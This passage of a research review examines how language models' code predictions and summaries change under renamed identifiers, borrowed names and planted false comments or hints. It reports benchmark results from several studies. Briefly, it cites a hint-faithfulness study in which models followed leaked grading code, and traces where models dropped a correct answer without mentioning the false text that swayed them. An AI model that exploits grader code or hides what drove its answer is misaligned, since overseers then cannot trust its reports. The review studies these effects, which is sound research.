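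Le and colleagues have released their renamed classes, with all four kinds of new names, as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf. If familiar names help a model recall a published answer, its score on renamed code should be a better measure of how well it follows the operations.

The argument that ClassEval-Obf is more reliable is less convincing. Le and colleagues report that most gaps between scores on original and renamed code are between 3% and 7%, and take this as a sign that the new benchmark measures reasoning more stably. But a small gap only means that a model did about as well on both versions, which would also happen if renaming had no effect on memory. Averaging over the four kinds of names also mixes different abilities. DeepSeek V3 lost 0.2 points with cross-domain names and 20.7 with look-alikes, and the larger loss probably has as much to do with copying awkward strings as with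 understanding programs. The scores for placeholders and misleading names are more useful when reported separately, because comparing them helps show whether models trust false names.

### Why contest programs lose more

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested renaming on a much larger set of questions: the 800 functions in CRUXEval and 479 LiveCodeBench questions based on 85 contest solutions. They first removed comments and standardised the layout, so that the original and renamed versions differed only in their names. They then renamed functions to f, f1 and so on, and variables to Var_1, Var_2 and so on. They ran each renamed program to check that it still worked.

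One of the contest solutions, minimumCost, takes a string such as '0011'. Wherever two neighbouring characters differ, it counts the characters on each side of the change and adds the smaller count to a total. In '0011' the only change is in the middle, with two characters on each side, so the function returns 2. After renaming, the model has to predict the output of f(Var_1='0011'), and the steps are the same. But as with minPossibleSum, a model may recognise the contest problem from the function's original name, and renaming makes this harder.

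Lam and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 with direct answering. In the May 2025 version of their results, placeholder names lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench but by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.8% to 57.1% on LiveCodeBench but lost less than 2 points on CRUXEval. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar pattern.

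Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to function names. Every function in CRUXEval is already called f, so renaming can only remove variable names. In LiveCodeBench, renaming also removes function names such as minimumCost, which often describe the result the function computes. This would help explain the drops on contest code that Le and colleagues found striking. Variable names in that code are typically only two characters long, so removing names seemed likely to lose little information, but function names can be long and descriptive, such as makeSmallestPalindrome.

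This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The obvious test is to rename only the functions and leave the variables alone, as Wang and colleagues did for code search. Other differences between the benchmarks could also matter. The LiveCodeBench programs are human solutions to public problems, which models may have seen many times in training under their original names, while a language model wrote the CRUXEval functions for the benchmark. Stronger models may also know more contest problems, which would fit the large losses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Three of the four Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not follow the pattern and lost more on CRUXEval than on LiveCodeBench.

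Lam and colleagues also suggest that meaningful names help models see past junk code, but their results support this less than they seem to. Inserting junk code that never affects the result lowered scores by 8 points on CRUXEval and only 4 on LiveCodeBench, where there were meaningful function names to help. If the names made the difference, removing them and adding junk together should do much more harm on LiveCodeBench than the two changes do separately. When Lam and colleagues combined these changes with a third, which rewrites conditions in a roundabout way, scores on LiveCodeBench fell by 15.5 points, while the three separate losses add up to 14.0. On CRUXEval, which had no such names, scores fell by 13.2 points, against a sum of 11.8. The extra loss from combining the changes was about the same on both benchmarks.

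The final version of *CodeCrash*, which Lam and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, leads with larger figures, an average relative drop of 23.2% with direct answering and 13.8% with a chain of thought. These averages cover false comments and false hints as well as changes to the code, so they don't measure the effect of renaming alone. In the conference slides, renaming is one of three changes in the combined structural test. The averages were almost the same in May, at 23.2% and 13.7%, so the renaming results behind them had probably not changed much either.

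### Reasoning models and the gap in 2026

When Lam and colleagues applied all three structural changes together, a chain of thought cut the average relative drop from 24.6% with direct answering to 14.6%. For GPT-4o, it cut the drop from 19.7% to 4.9%. They did not publish a chain-of-thought result for renaming alone.

The reasoning models of early 2025 were barely affected. Lam and colleagues gave the combined test to DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two reasoning settings. The largest drop was 1.75 points, for o3-mini at its low setting on CRUXEval. But the models reasoned more. At its high setting, o3-mini used an average of 1,084 tokens on the original LiveCodeBench questions and 2,632 on the altered ones. Junk code makes a program longer, so the increase can't all be due to renaming.

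A newer result suggests that reasoning has not solved the problem for every model. When Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables in CRUXEval, Gemini 3 Pro lost less than 1 point and GPT-5 Nano lost about 3, while GPT-5.2 lost more than 23. GPT-5.2 fell almost as far, to 76.4%, when they made other surface-level changes to the code, so it may be sensitive to how code is written in general and not to names in particular. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are both leading models and were released within weeks of each other, yet they reacted very differently, so we can't safely guess how their successors would do.

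Those three models, all from 2025, are the most recent with published results for predicting the output of renamed code. No such results appear to exist for the leading models of late 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did well on the contest programs that Chen and colleagues used, have no published results on renamed code either.

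The closest evidence for a newer model comes from a different task, turning deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* tested Claude Opus 4.6 on this task and found that when the scrambled code contained wrong but plausible names, the model tended to keep them. A model can copy a wrong name and still predict the code's output correctly, so this is not evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 would get the output wrong.

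## Do false comments and docstrings change what a model predicts?

False comments also make predictions worse, and for models from 2024 and early 2025 they did more harm than placeholder names. A comment can describe what a program does, so it can contradict the code more directly than a name can. The best evidence comes from another part of *CodeCrash*, in which Lam and colleagues kept the original names and added false text to the programs. When 17 models answered directly, each kind of false text lowered their scores by between a fifth and a quarter on average. The drop was smaller when the models used a chain of thought. Reasoning models' scores fell little, except for those of OpenAI's o3-mini, which was often wrong when a comment gave a false answer.

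### Three kinds of false text

The test uses the same 1,279 questions as the renaming experiment, with the original comments already removed. Lam and colleagues asked GPT-4o for realistic but misleading messages about each kind of statement. For variable assignments, they asked for comments that would make a variable seem useless, with a blank for the variable's name. They then chose 20 messages by hand for each kind of statement, such as loops and conditions, and 5 for each common operation on lists, sets and text. Software inserted the messages beside matching statements and ran each altered program to check that it still worked.

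Here is one of the CRUXEval programs with two of its five false comments, in shortened form:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    result = {}
    for d in (a, b, c):
        result.update(dict.fromkeys(d))  # changes nothing
    return result  # always an empty dictionary
```

The loop adds the items in each input to a dictionary as keys, all with the value None. Given (1,), (1,) and (1, 2), the function returns {1: None, 2: None}. A reader who believed the comments would answer {}, the empty dictionary.

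Some messages are not about the result. In minimumCost, the contest solution that returns 2 for '0011', one comment is about a condition that will supposedly be removed in a future version, and another describes a function that turns every input into zero.

In a separate condition, messages from the same collection appear inside print statements. Python displays these messages when it runs the program, but they don't affect what the function returns. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models that reuses these conditions, describes the purpose as testing whether the effect depends on a particular format. If models had learned to trust comments specifically, the same messages should do less harm as print statements.

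The remaining condition uses a *hint*, a single comment that states a plausible but wrong output. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the program and its correct output and had it change the output to a plausible alternative. They checked that the new output was wrong, then placed the hint beside the function's definition or its return statement. For minimumCost, the hint is "The return value is 3". Comparing hints with the other comments shows whether one specific wrong answer misleads a model more than many general comments claiming that code does nothing.

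None of the conditions adds true or irrelevant comments, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from having extra text, whether or not it is false. As a rough comparison, the junk code in the renaming experiment lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points on CRUXEval and 4 on LiveCodeBench, while false comments lowered it by 12 and 16. Extra text is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop on LiveCodeBench, although junk code is an imperfect stand-in for true or irrelevant comments.

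### How much accuracy the models lost

The next table gives relative drops, in percent, averaged over the 17 models. A relative drop is the loss as a share of the original score. For example, with false comments, GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.5% to 45.7%, a loss of 18.8 percentage points, or a relative drop of 29%.

| False text | CRUXEval, direct | LiveCodeBench, direct | CRUXEval, chain of thought | LiveCodeBench, chain of thought |
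|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 21.3 | 29.4 | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| Print statements | 21.5 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 23.5 |
| Hint | 12.4 | 33.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

Lam and colleagues' overall averages of 23.2% and 13.8% also include the combined structural changes. For false text alone, the averages are about 22.7% with direct answering and 13.5% with a chain of thought.

With direct answering, print statements lowered scores almost exactly as much as comments did, so the effect does not depend on the text being a comment. Individual models differed, however. Llama 3.1 70B lost 22% of its score with comments and 31% with print statements, while GPT-4o mini lost 36% and 25%. These differences were fairly stable, as the format that did more harm on one benchmark also did more harm on the other for 14 of the 17 models.

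False comments lowered scores by about twice as many points as placeholder names did on LiveCodeBench, and by about five times as many on CRUXEval, where the functions had no descriptive names to replace.

The effect of hints varied widely between models. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 percentage points with false comments but 32 with a hint, which lowered its score from 73.8% to 41.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost more with false comments (34 points) than with a hint (13). A model that resists one kind of false text may therefore be easy to mislead with another.

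Lam and colleagues think hints did more harm on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval because its programs are more complex, and models take the offered answer when they cannot work out their own. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks were about equally hard for these models, which averaged 59% accuracy on CRUXEval and 54% on LiveCodeBench when answering directly on the original programs. The difference may also come from the form of the answers. Many LiveCodeBench programs return a single number, and a wrong number is hard to spot without doing the calculation. CRUXEval functions often return text or lists, where a wrong output may look wrong at a glance.

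False comments usually lowered larger models' scores less. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell by about half, but Qwen2.5 72B's fell by only 15%. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model lost 25% and its largest lost 10%. Among Google's models, though, the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash lost more than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The programs in this test contain far more false comments than ordinary code does. Lam and colleagues varied the number by giving Qwen models CRUXEval programs in which each possible position had a 10% chance of a false comment, then 20%, and so on. Accuracy fell as false comments became more common, and fell fastest for the small models. A single outdated comment about a loop would therefore probably do much less harm than the table suggests. But a hint is also a single comment, and it did comparable harm, so the content of a comment matters as well as the number of comments.

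### When false comments raise the score

In CRUXEval's companion task, models must find an input that produces a given output. When they answered directly, false comments surprisingly raised the average score by 4% in relative terms, while hints suggesting a wrong input lowered it by 20%.

A case from GPT-4o shows how false comments can help. The function applies rules to text, such as reversing it or putting it in capitals, and GPT-4o had to find an input that produces 'HI~'. Without comments, GPT-4o chose rules that reversed the text after capitalising it, and its answer was wrong. With the false comments, it noted that most of the operations supposedly had no effect, and it looked for an input that would not trigger any of them. Such an input is a valid answer because the function returns 'HI~' unchanged if no rule applies to it.

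Output prediction has only one right answer, so this shortcut rarely works there. A stable or rising score also doesn't prove that a model ignored the false text, because GPT-4o relied on that text in this case and scored higher.

### What a chain of thought changed

Writing out the steps helped most against hints, reducing the average relative drop over both benchmarks from 20.1% to 6.2%. The drop fell from 24.3% to 14.9% for comments, and only from 23.8% to 19.5% for print statements.

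Part of that improvement arises because a chain of thought makes models much more accurate on the original programs, so a loss of the same number of points is a smaller share of the score. In percentage points, the average loss from hints fell from 11.1 to 4.6 and the loss from comments from 13.5 to 11.0, but the loss from print statements rose from 13.3 to 14.6. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 17 points to print statements when it answered directly and 32 when it wrote out its steps.

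False print statements probably harm predictions more than false comments do because they are part of what runs. A model can skip comments while tracing a program, but a faithful trace includes every print statement, so the model copies the false message into its reasoning and may later treat it as fact.

Qwen2.5 72B made this mistake on a function that counts how often each character occurs in a text. The input had seven different characters, so the correct output was a list of seven ones. One false message described a return statement that does not depend on any variable and gives an empty list. Qwen listed the printed messages and worked out all seven counts correctly, but then wrote "since the return statement is independent of any variables, it returns an empty list" and gave the empty list as its final answer. Lam and colleagues call this weakness "distractibility", meaning that false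 text in the program leads the model away from correct reasoning. They use "rationalization" for cases where a model generates reasons why a false hint about the output is right.

Sometimes the model gives no justification for its wrong answer, and its explanation shows little sign of the false comment's influence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to find the length of the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers alternately rise and fall by one. For [2, 3, 4, 3, 4] the answer is 4, and the hint was 3. Claude's trace reached 4 at the last step, but the next line gave the final value as 3. Without the hint, the same model traced the same steps and answered 4. GPT-4o made a similar mistake on the dictionary function above. It worked out the right contents, then concluded that the update had no effect, without mentioning a comment in its written steps.

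These cases show that false text can override a correct trace, but Lam and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The accuracy figures measure only whether answers were right, so they do not show how often a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

### Reasoning models and the cost of a contradiction

Lam and colleagues also gave the false text to the three reasoning models from their combined structural test. The table gives the results on LiveCodeBench. The middle columns show losses in percentage points, and the last two show the average number of reasoning tokens each model used.

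| Model | Original accuracy | Loss, comments | Loss, print statements | Loss, hint | Tokens, original | Tokens, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 99.0% | 12.3 | 3.5 | 19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high | 100% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

All of these models lost more with comments than with print statements, the opposite of the usual result with a chain of thought. Lam and colleagues suggest that these models still tend to treat comments as authoritative but correctly treat printed messages as irrelevant to the return value.

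DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always rejected the hints, but they used two to three times as many tokens to do so. The contradiction between the hints and the code evidently affected how they reasoned even when their answers stayed the same, so measuring accuracy alone would miss the effect.

o3-mini lost 20 points to hints at the low reasoning setting and 28 at the high setting, where it used more than ten times as many tokens. The 20,000-token limit can't fully explain the larger loss. Some answers at the high setting reached the limit and could have been cut off, but if every wrong answer had used 20,000 tokens, the average would have been above 5,600, and it was 3,767. Lam and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning can deepen a model's confusion about a contradiction. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B show that it doesn't always do so, so something about o3-mini may be responsible.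 Each model answered each question only once.

On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning ran past 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues examined one of these cases closely. The function minimumSum returns the smallest sum of three numbers in a list, taken in order, where the middle one is larger than the other two. The list [6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5] falls and then rises, so it contains no such group and the function returns −1, but the hint was 12.

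QwQ-32B traced the loops and got −1, then checked its work and got −1 again. It mentioned the hint only after that. It ran through the program several more times with the same result, then began searching for three numbers that add up to 12. The list contains 3, 4 and 5, so the model kept trying to explain why 12 ought to be right. Eventually it wrote that it was confused, then repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until the system stopped it.

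Lam and colleagues call this "Reasoning Collapse" and compare it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they hold conflicting beliefs. As evidence, they count words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which became more frequent as the reasoning went on. This shows that the text became more hesitant, but not what caused the loop. The collapse occurred on under 1% of questions, but QwQ-32B's total loss from hints on LiveCodeBench was only five questions, so these four cases may account for most of it.

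### Trust in the code's text or deference to the prompt?

A comment such as "The return value is 3" is unusual in real code. It answers the exact question in the prompt, so the model may take it as a suggestion from the user. Chat models sometimes go along with a user's mistaken opinion, so the hint test may measure that habit instead of trust in what code is supposed to do.

There is some evidence that a model can resist a user's opinion and still rely on an answer it finds in code. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports tests of thirty models, run by an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The models answered multiple-choice questions with planted hints. One kind of hint was the user's opinion. Another was a short piece of code that seemed to come from a hidden grading program and accepted only one of the options. Claude Sonnet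 4.5, from 2025, hardly ever adopted a user's wrong opinion, but the false grading code changed its answers far more than any other hint did.

The same experiment is one of the few with results on 2026 models. All thirty models sometimes followed false hints, and the newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models did so most. Nearly all followed them more often on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than on the easier MMLU, which supports the idea that models rely more on hints when a question is difficult. But the questions did not require models to work out what a program does. Leaked grading code is also good evidence of which option will be marked correct, even when that option is false, so a model that uses it is not simply making a mistake about the question.

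Lam and colleagues ran a more direct check by telling three models to ignore the comments. If the models relied on comments only to please the user, this instruction should have solved the problem. These are their accuracies on LiveCodeBench, in percent:

| Model and prompt | Original | Comments | Comments, told to ignore | Hint | Hint, told to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
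| DeepSeek V3, direct | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, direct | 54.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 32.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek V3, chain of thought | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 90.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chain of thought | 90.4 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

Telling the models to ignore the comments made almost no difference when they answered directly. Sycophancy doesn't explain this well, because relying on the comments went against the user's request. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek V3 recovered more than half of what it had lost to false comments, so it had probably been treating some of them as relevant information until the prompt told it not to. The other two models gained much less.

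Models may also detect false text but not mention it unless asked. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on faulty requests to write code. Some requests contained false comments and hints like those in *CodeCrash*, while others lacked necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pointed out the fault in 23% of requests without prompting and in 81% when told to check for errors. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the rates were 12% and 71%. These figures combine all the kinds of fault, so the rates for false text alone may differ. They also come only from faulty requests, so a model that reports a problem whenever it is asked for one would score well.

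Deference is a more serious objection to the hint results than to the others. The false comments and print statements describe parts of the program, as real comments do, and they lowered scores about as much as the hints did. Researchers could measure deference separately by putting the same wrong output in the user's message, outside the code, and comparing the drop in scores with the drop caused by a hint inside the program.

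### When the docstring and the body disagree

In real code, false descriptions are often docstrings, which can go out of date when someone edits the function's code. *CodeCrash* puts some of its comments beside function definitions but does not test docstrings separately.

*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents Documentary, a tool that looks for such conflicts by having a language model write a new function body from the docstring. A model then compares the new body with the original. If the model judges them equivalent, the tool accepts the docstring. Otherwise, the model describes the differences, finds the part of the docstring responsible and rewrites it, and the process repeats.

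For compute_max, a body generated from the docstring about the largest number in a list should find the maximum, whereas the original adds the numbers up. This difference between two pieces of code may be easier to detect than a conflict between English and code. But the method still depends on a model to detect it, and a model that relies on the function's name to interpret the original body could wrongly label the two bodies equivalent.

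Documentary also treats the function body the developer wrote as correct. It would change the docstring of compute_max to describe a sum, which is right if the docstring is out of date. But if the programmer wanted the maximum, the tool would leave the bug in place and remove the best clue to it.

A model that writes tests also has to choose between what the code does and what its documentation says. A test that expects compute_max([3, 9, 4]) to return 16 records the actual behaviour. It passes today, but it will fail if someone later fixes the function to return the maximum instead of the sum. A test that expects 9 matches the documentation and fails at once, which alerts the programmer to the conflict. The correct output prediction is 16, but 9 is probably the better value to use in a test. A high score on output prediction therefore does not mean that a model will write tests that catch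 this kind of bug.

Coding agents can face this conflict across a whole project, because many projects include an instruction file with rules for how agents should write code, and the file can go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tests this with 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently follows certain conventions and the instruction file specifies different ones. An agent has to add a feature to each project, which requires choosing between the two sets of conventions four or five times. Each kind of convention appears in the code in some projects and in the instruction file in others, so an agent's general preference for one style cannot explain the result.

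As the title states, agents tend to follow the instruction files over the existing code. This is evidence about current agents, but the conflict is over how to write new code, not what existing code does. An instruction file is also addressed to the agent, so the agent has good reason to follow it and could do so even if it understood the existing code perfectly.

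## Do a model's answers move toward what the names say?

When researchers replaced the names in a program with names from an unrelated one, models from 2024 and earlier often treated the program as if it were the unrelated one. There is less evidence on newer models, but it suggests that they follow the code more often and that a model can copy a false name without treating it as accurate.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether false names steer a model's answers, because a wrong answer counts the same whether it comes from lost cues, distraction or steering. Taking the false names from a second program with a known purpose helps, because the model's mistakes can then be compared with that purpose. A model that relies on the names should make more mistakes that fit the second program's purpose than a model that has only lost some cues.

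### An early test with swapped functions

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, ran an early test of this kind using Python's built-in functions, whose names a program can reassign. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` prints and `print` measures length. The correct code for printing the length of x is then `len(print(x))`, which looks wrong. The familiar `print(len(x))` would print x and then crash.

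The researchers built 1,000 items like this from real functions on GitHub. Chat models saw both versions of each function and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would score about 50%, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models 10 to 18% of the time. Confusion cannot explain scores that far below chance. The models consistently preferred the version where the names had their usual meanings.

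Still, this is an extreme case. `len` and `print` are among the most familiar names in Python, and hardly anyone would swap them on purpose, so a model might treat the first line as a mistake. Names that programmers choose for their own functions have much weaker associations.

### Borrowing names from another program

Shen and colleagues tested names of that weaker kind with Face/Off in September 2026. For each program, they picked a second one at random, which they call the donor, and moved its names into the first program, matching them by type and order of appearance. For example, the donor's function name replaced the original function name, and its variable names replaced the original variable names.

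This is the summing function with names from an invented donor that checks email addresses:

```python
def is_valid_email(address):
    domain = 0
    for part in address:
        domain = domain + part
    return domain
```

The code still adds up a list. When asked whether the code adds up numbers or checks an email address, a model should choose the first description if it follows the operations and the second if it relies on the names.

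The researchers first asked the models whether a description matched a program. They used 600 programs from CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented functions from public projects, and paired each with its true description and with an unrelated one. GPT-4o mini accepted 77% of the true descriptions with the original names, 59% with placeholders and 39% with borrowed names. It still rejected nearly all the unrelated ones. The other three models also accepted fewer true descriptions after each change. But rejecting the true description doesn't mean a model would accept the donor's description, so these results could still come from lost cues or distraction.

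In the next test, the model therefore had to choose between the true description and the donor's, shown side by side. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

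Placeholders made almost no difference to three of the four models, which still chose correctly about 99% of the time. Losing the cues in the original names therefore cannot explain why borrowed names lowered their scores by 20 to 25 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo's result is harder to interpret. It had already lost 11 points with placeholders, and its 52% with borrowed names is about what random guessing would give. It may have followed the names in nearly half the programs or guessed in most of them.

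The other models may also have been guessing because the borrowed names clashed with the code. To get 24% of the choices wrong by guessing at random, GPT-4o mini would have had to guess on about 48% of the programs, up from almost none with placeholders. That seems unlikely, but the experiment does not rule it out. Shen and colleagues do not report a condition that would help test this, in which the names come from a third program that neither description fits. Those names should cause about as many mistakes as the donor's if the clash itself is the problem, but few if models trust what the names mean.

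The names influenced these models' answers but didn't determine most of them. A model that relied only on the names would have chosen the donor's description almost every time, but the three stronger models chose it for 21 to 27% of the programs. They may have avoided it partly because calls to functions defined elsewhere kept their original names. In a separate version of the matching test, the researchers took programs that already had placeholders and hid most of these outside names too. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 4 points, compared with programs that had a similar amount of extra code.

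All four models date from 2024 or earlier and were far behind the leading models when the results appeared. The choice test has no results for a reasoning model, so it is unclear whether a long chain of thought would protect against borrowed names here, as it mostly did against renaming in output prediction.

### Summaries that share words with the donor

A model that writes its own summary can mix information from the code and the names. To look for this, Shen and colleagues measured how similar each summary of a program with borrowed names was to the program's own description, the donor's description and an unrelated one. The summaries resembled the donor's description more than the unrelated one, but less than the program's own. The same was true when they were compared with the model's summaries of the original program and the donor. So on average, the summaries moved only part of the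 way toward the donor.

These similarity scores count shared words, so they are a crude measure of what a summary means. If a model correctly wrote that `is_valid_email` adds up the items in a list, its summary would still share "valid" and "email" with the donor's description.

Word overlap between the code and the reference description also affects the usual scores for summaries. *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2024) tested CodeT5, a small 2021 model, and Llama 2, from 2023, on Python functions from CodeXGLUE, a standard benchmark drawn from CodeSearchNet. Its reference descriptions come from developers' documentation, which often rewords the function's name. The models generally scored higher when more of the reference description also appeared in the code. When there was no overlap, about half of the summaries scored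 zero. A model can therefore get a fairly good score by turning the function's name into a sentence. Removing the name will lower the score however well the model understands the code.

Shen and colleagues point out that only 2 of their 600 descriptions contain the function's exact name. The problem remains, though, because a description can use the words in a name without containing the exact name. For example, "checks whether an email is valid" uses every word in `is_valid_email`.

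Another of their experiments shows how much the score depends on the words in the code. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-3.5-turbo's one-sentence summaries scored 18.8 with the original names, 15.0 with placeholders and 12.8 with borrowed names. The researchers then took programs with their original names and put every token in random order, which left no working code. The summaries still scored 15.0, the same as for intact programs with placeholders. The other models' scores fell similarly when the names changed, and the prompts and extra training that the researchers tried did not fully close the gap.

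The function's name seems to matter most. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, the average score was 16.8 after replacing a function name, 18.5 after a parameter (a name for an input) and 19.0 after a local variable. Function names appeared only about once per program, and the other two kinds two or three times, so repetition doesn't explain the difference.

### Finishing a program for the wrong purpose

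Code completion avoids the problem of shared words, because researchers can run the finished program against tests. Borrowed names did much more harm than placeholders in these tests. But a failed test doesn't show what task the code was written to do, so Shen and colleagues also read some of the failed programs.

One of the programs computes the mean absolute deviation of some numbers, which is their average distance from the mean. GPT-3.5-turbo saw the start of the function, including a line that computes the mean, and had to write the rest. It did this correctly with the original names and with placeholders. The borrowed names came from a function that counts even and odd numbers. This is a slightly simplified version of the result, with a comment to mark where the model took over:

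```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
    # the model's continuation starts here
    even_count = len([x for x in num if x % 2 == 0])
    odd_count = len(num) - even_count
    return abs(even_count - odd_count)
```

The model counted the even numbers, overwrote the mean with that count and returned the difference between the two counts. This matches the subject of the donor program, but nothing in the operations suggests it. In another version, the researchers swapped two names in the original program, so the variable holding the mean was called `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo returned that variable immediately, as if the calculation were finished.

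The even and odd numbers are one clear example of steering, but there is no count of how many failures looked like it. The model also had little information besides the names, since it saw no description of the task and very little of the body. A human programmer might also have decided that the line computing the mean was a mistake.

### When nearby code settles the answer

Face/Off's control test with 317 variables leaves no need to guess what the author wanted, because the surrounding code already determines each variable's type. The researchers deleted comments and annotations that gave the type away. They changed only the variable's own name, either to a placeholder or to a real name that usually goes with a different type, and asked the model to pick from 15 types. These are the percentages of correct answers:

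| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Placeholder | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

None of the differences from the original name was statistically significant. The only significant difference in the test was that GPT-4o mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with placeholders (95% interval 1.2 to 9.8). This goes against the theory that models trust names.

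As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, this limits the main finding, since some of the damage in summarising and completion probably comes from missing information rather than misplaced trust.

In the choice test, however, borrowed names lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 23 points, and missing information doesn't explain the drop. The code was enough there too, since the model chose correctly 99% of the time with placeholders. The two tests differ in at least two other ways that could matter. The type test changed a single name and left all the others true, while the choice test replaced nearly all the names with a set that fitted together. Also, a variable's type often depends on one line, whereas working out what a function is for requires combining many lines. A type test in which all the names are false would help show which difference matters, but Face/Off doesn't include one.

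### Is a poorer summary a fault?

The summaries in *When Names Disappear* raise the same question about missing information on a larger scale. Le and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to summarise whole Python classes, the individual methods in those classes, and contest solutions. GPT-4o then graded each summary against a reference. The table gives the average grades out of 100 before and after renaming.

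| Code summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Contest solutions | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Class summaries got much worse, while summaries of contest solutions changed by less than six points for every model. (The paper's text gives Llama 4 Maverick's last score as 80.2, which doesn't affect the pattern.) As in the Minesweeper example, the operations in an ordinary class may not reveal its purpose, so a model that describes only the operations hasn't made a mistake.

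The grader's instructions reserve the top mark for a summary with the same meaning as the reference, so an accurate account of grid updates would lose marks against a reference about a game. The grades therefore don't show whether a summary is false or just less informative. They also combine the different kinds of new names, which hides any extra harm from misleading names.

But missing information only partly explains GPT-4o's large drop. With the original names, all four models scored within two points of each other on classes. After renaming, DeepSeek V3 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on the same code. Unless DeepSeek V3 remembered the classes from training, the renamed code must still have contained evidence of their purpose that GPT-4o failed to use. Grader bias is also unlikely to explain the drop, since the grader was GPT-4o itself.

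A confident summary of something the code doesn't do is a more serious fault than a vague summary, and it is easier to detect by changing the code but keeping the names.

### Changing the code and keeping the names

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to explain a program in plain English, then made a small change to the program's behaviour and asked for a new explanation. The model passed if a person comparing the two explanations could identify the change.

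One of their programs keeps numbers in a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest number comes first. Its `get_min` method returns the first item. After the researchers made it return the last item, GPT-4 still wrote that the method returned the smallest element. Ordinary text in a program can have the same effect. Another function printed customers' names and how much money was in their wallets. The changed version printed the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 described the output as wallet balances.

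On 50 short programs written by people, with three changes to each, GPT-4's explanations reflected 49.3% of the changes. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, reached 85.3%, missing 22 of the 150 changes. In nearly half of the cases where its explanation reflected the change, GPT-5.2 also described the changed code as a bug or otherwise wrong, as a reviewer would want. This improvement is a strong reason not to assume that the Face/Off results hold for current models, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model.

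These scores measure trust in names only indirectly. A model also failed if both explanations were accurate but too general to mention the detail that had changed. When an explanation did describe the old behaviour, the name may not have been the cause. Khatib and colleagues took merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, and removed a line that advances a counter. GPT-4 still wrote that the counter advanced, but it could have recognised the algorithm from its structure and described the textbook version. Repeating the test with placeholder names would help show whether the names or the structure caused the error, but the researchers did not do this.

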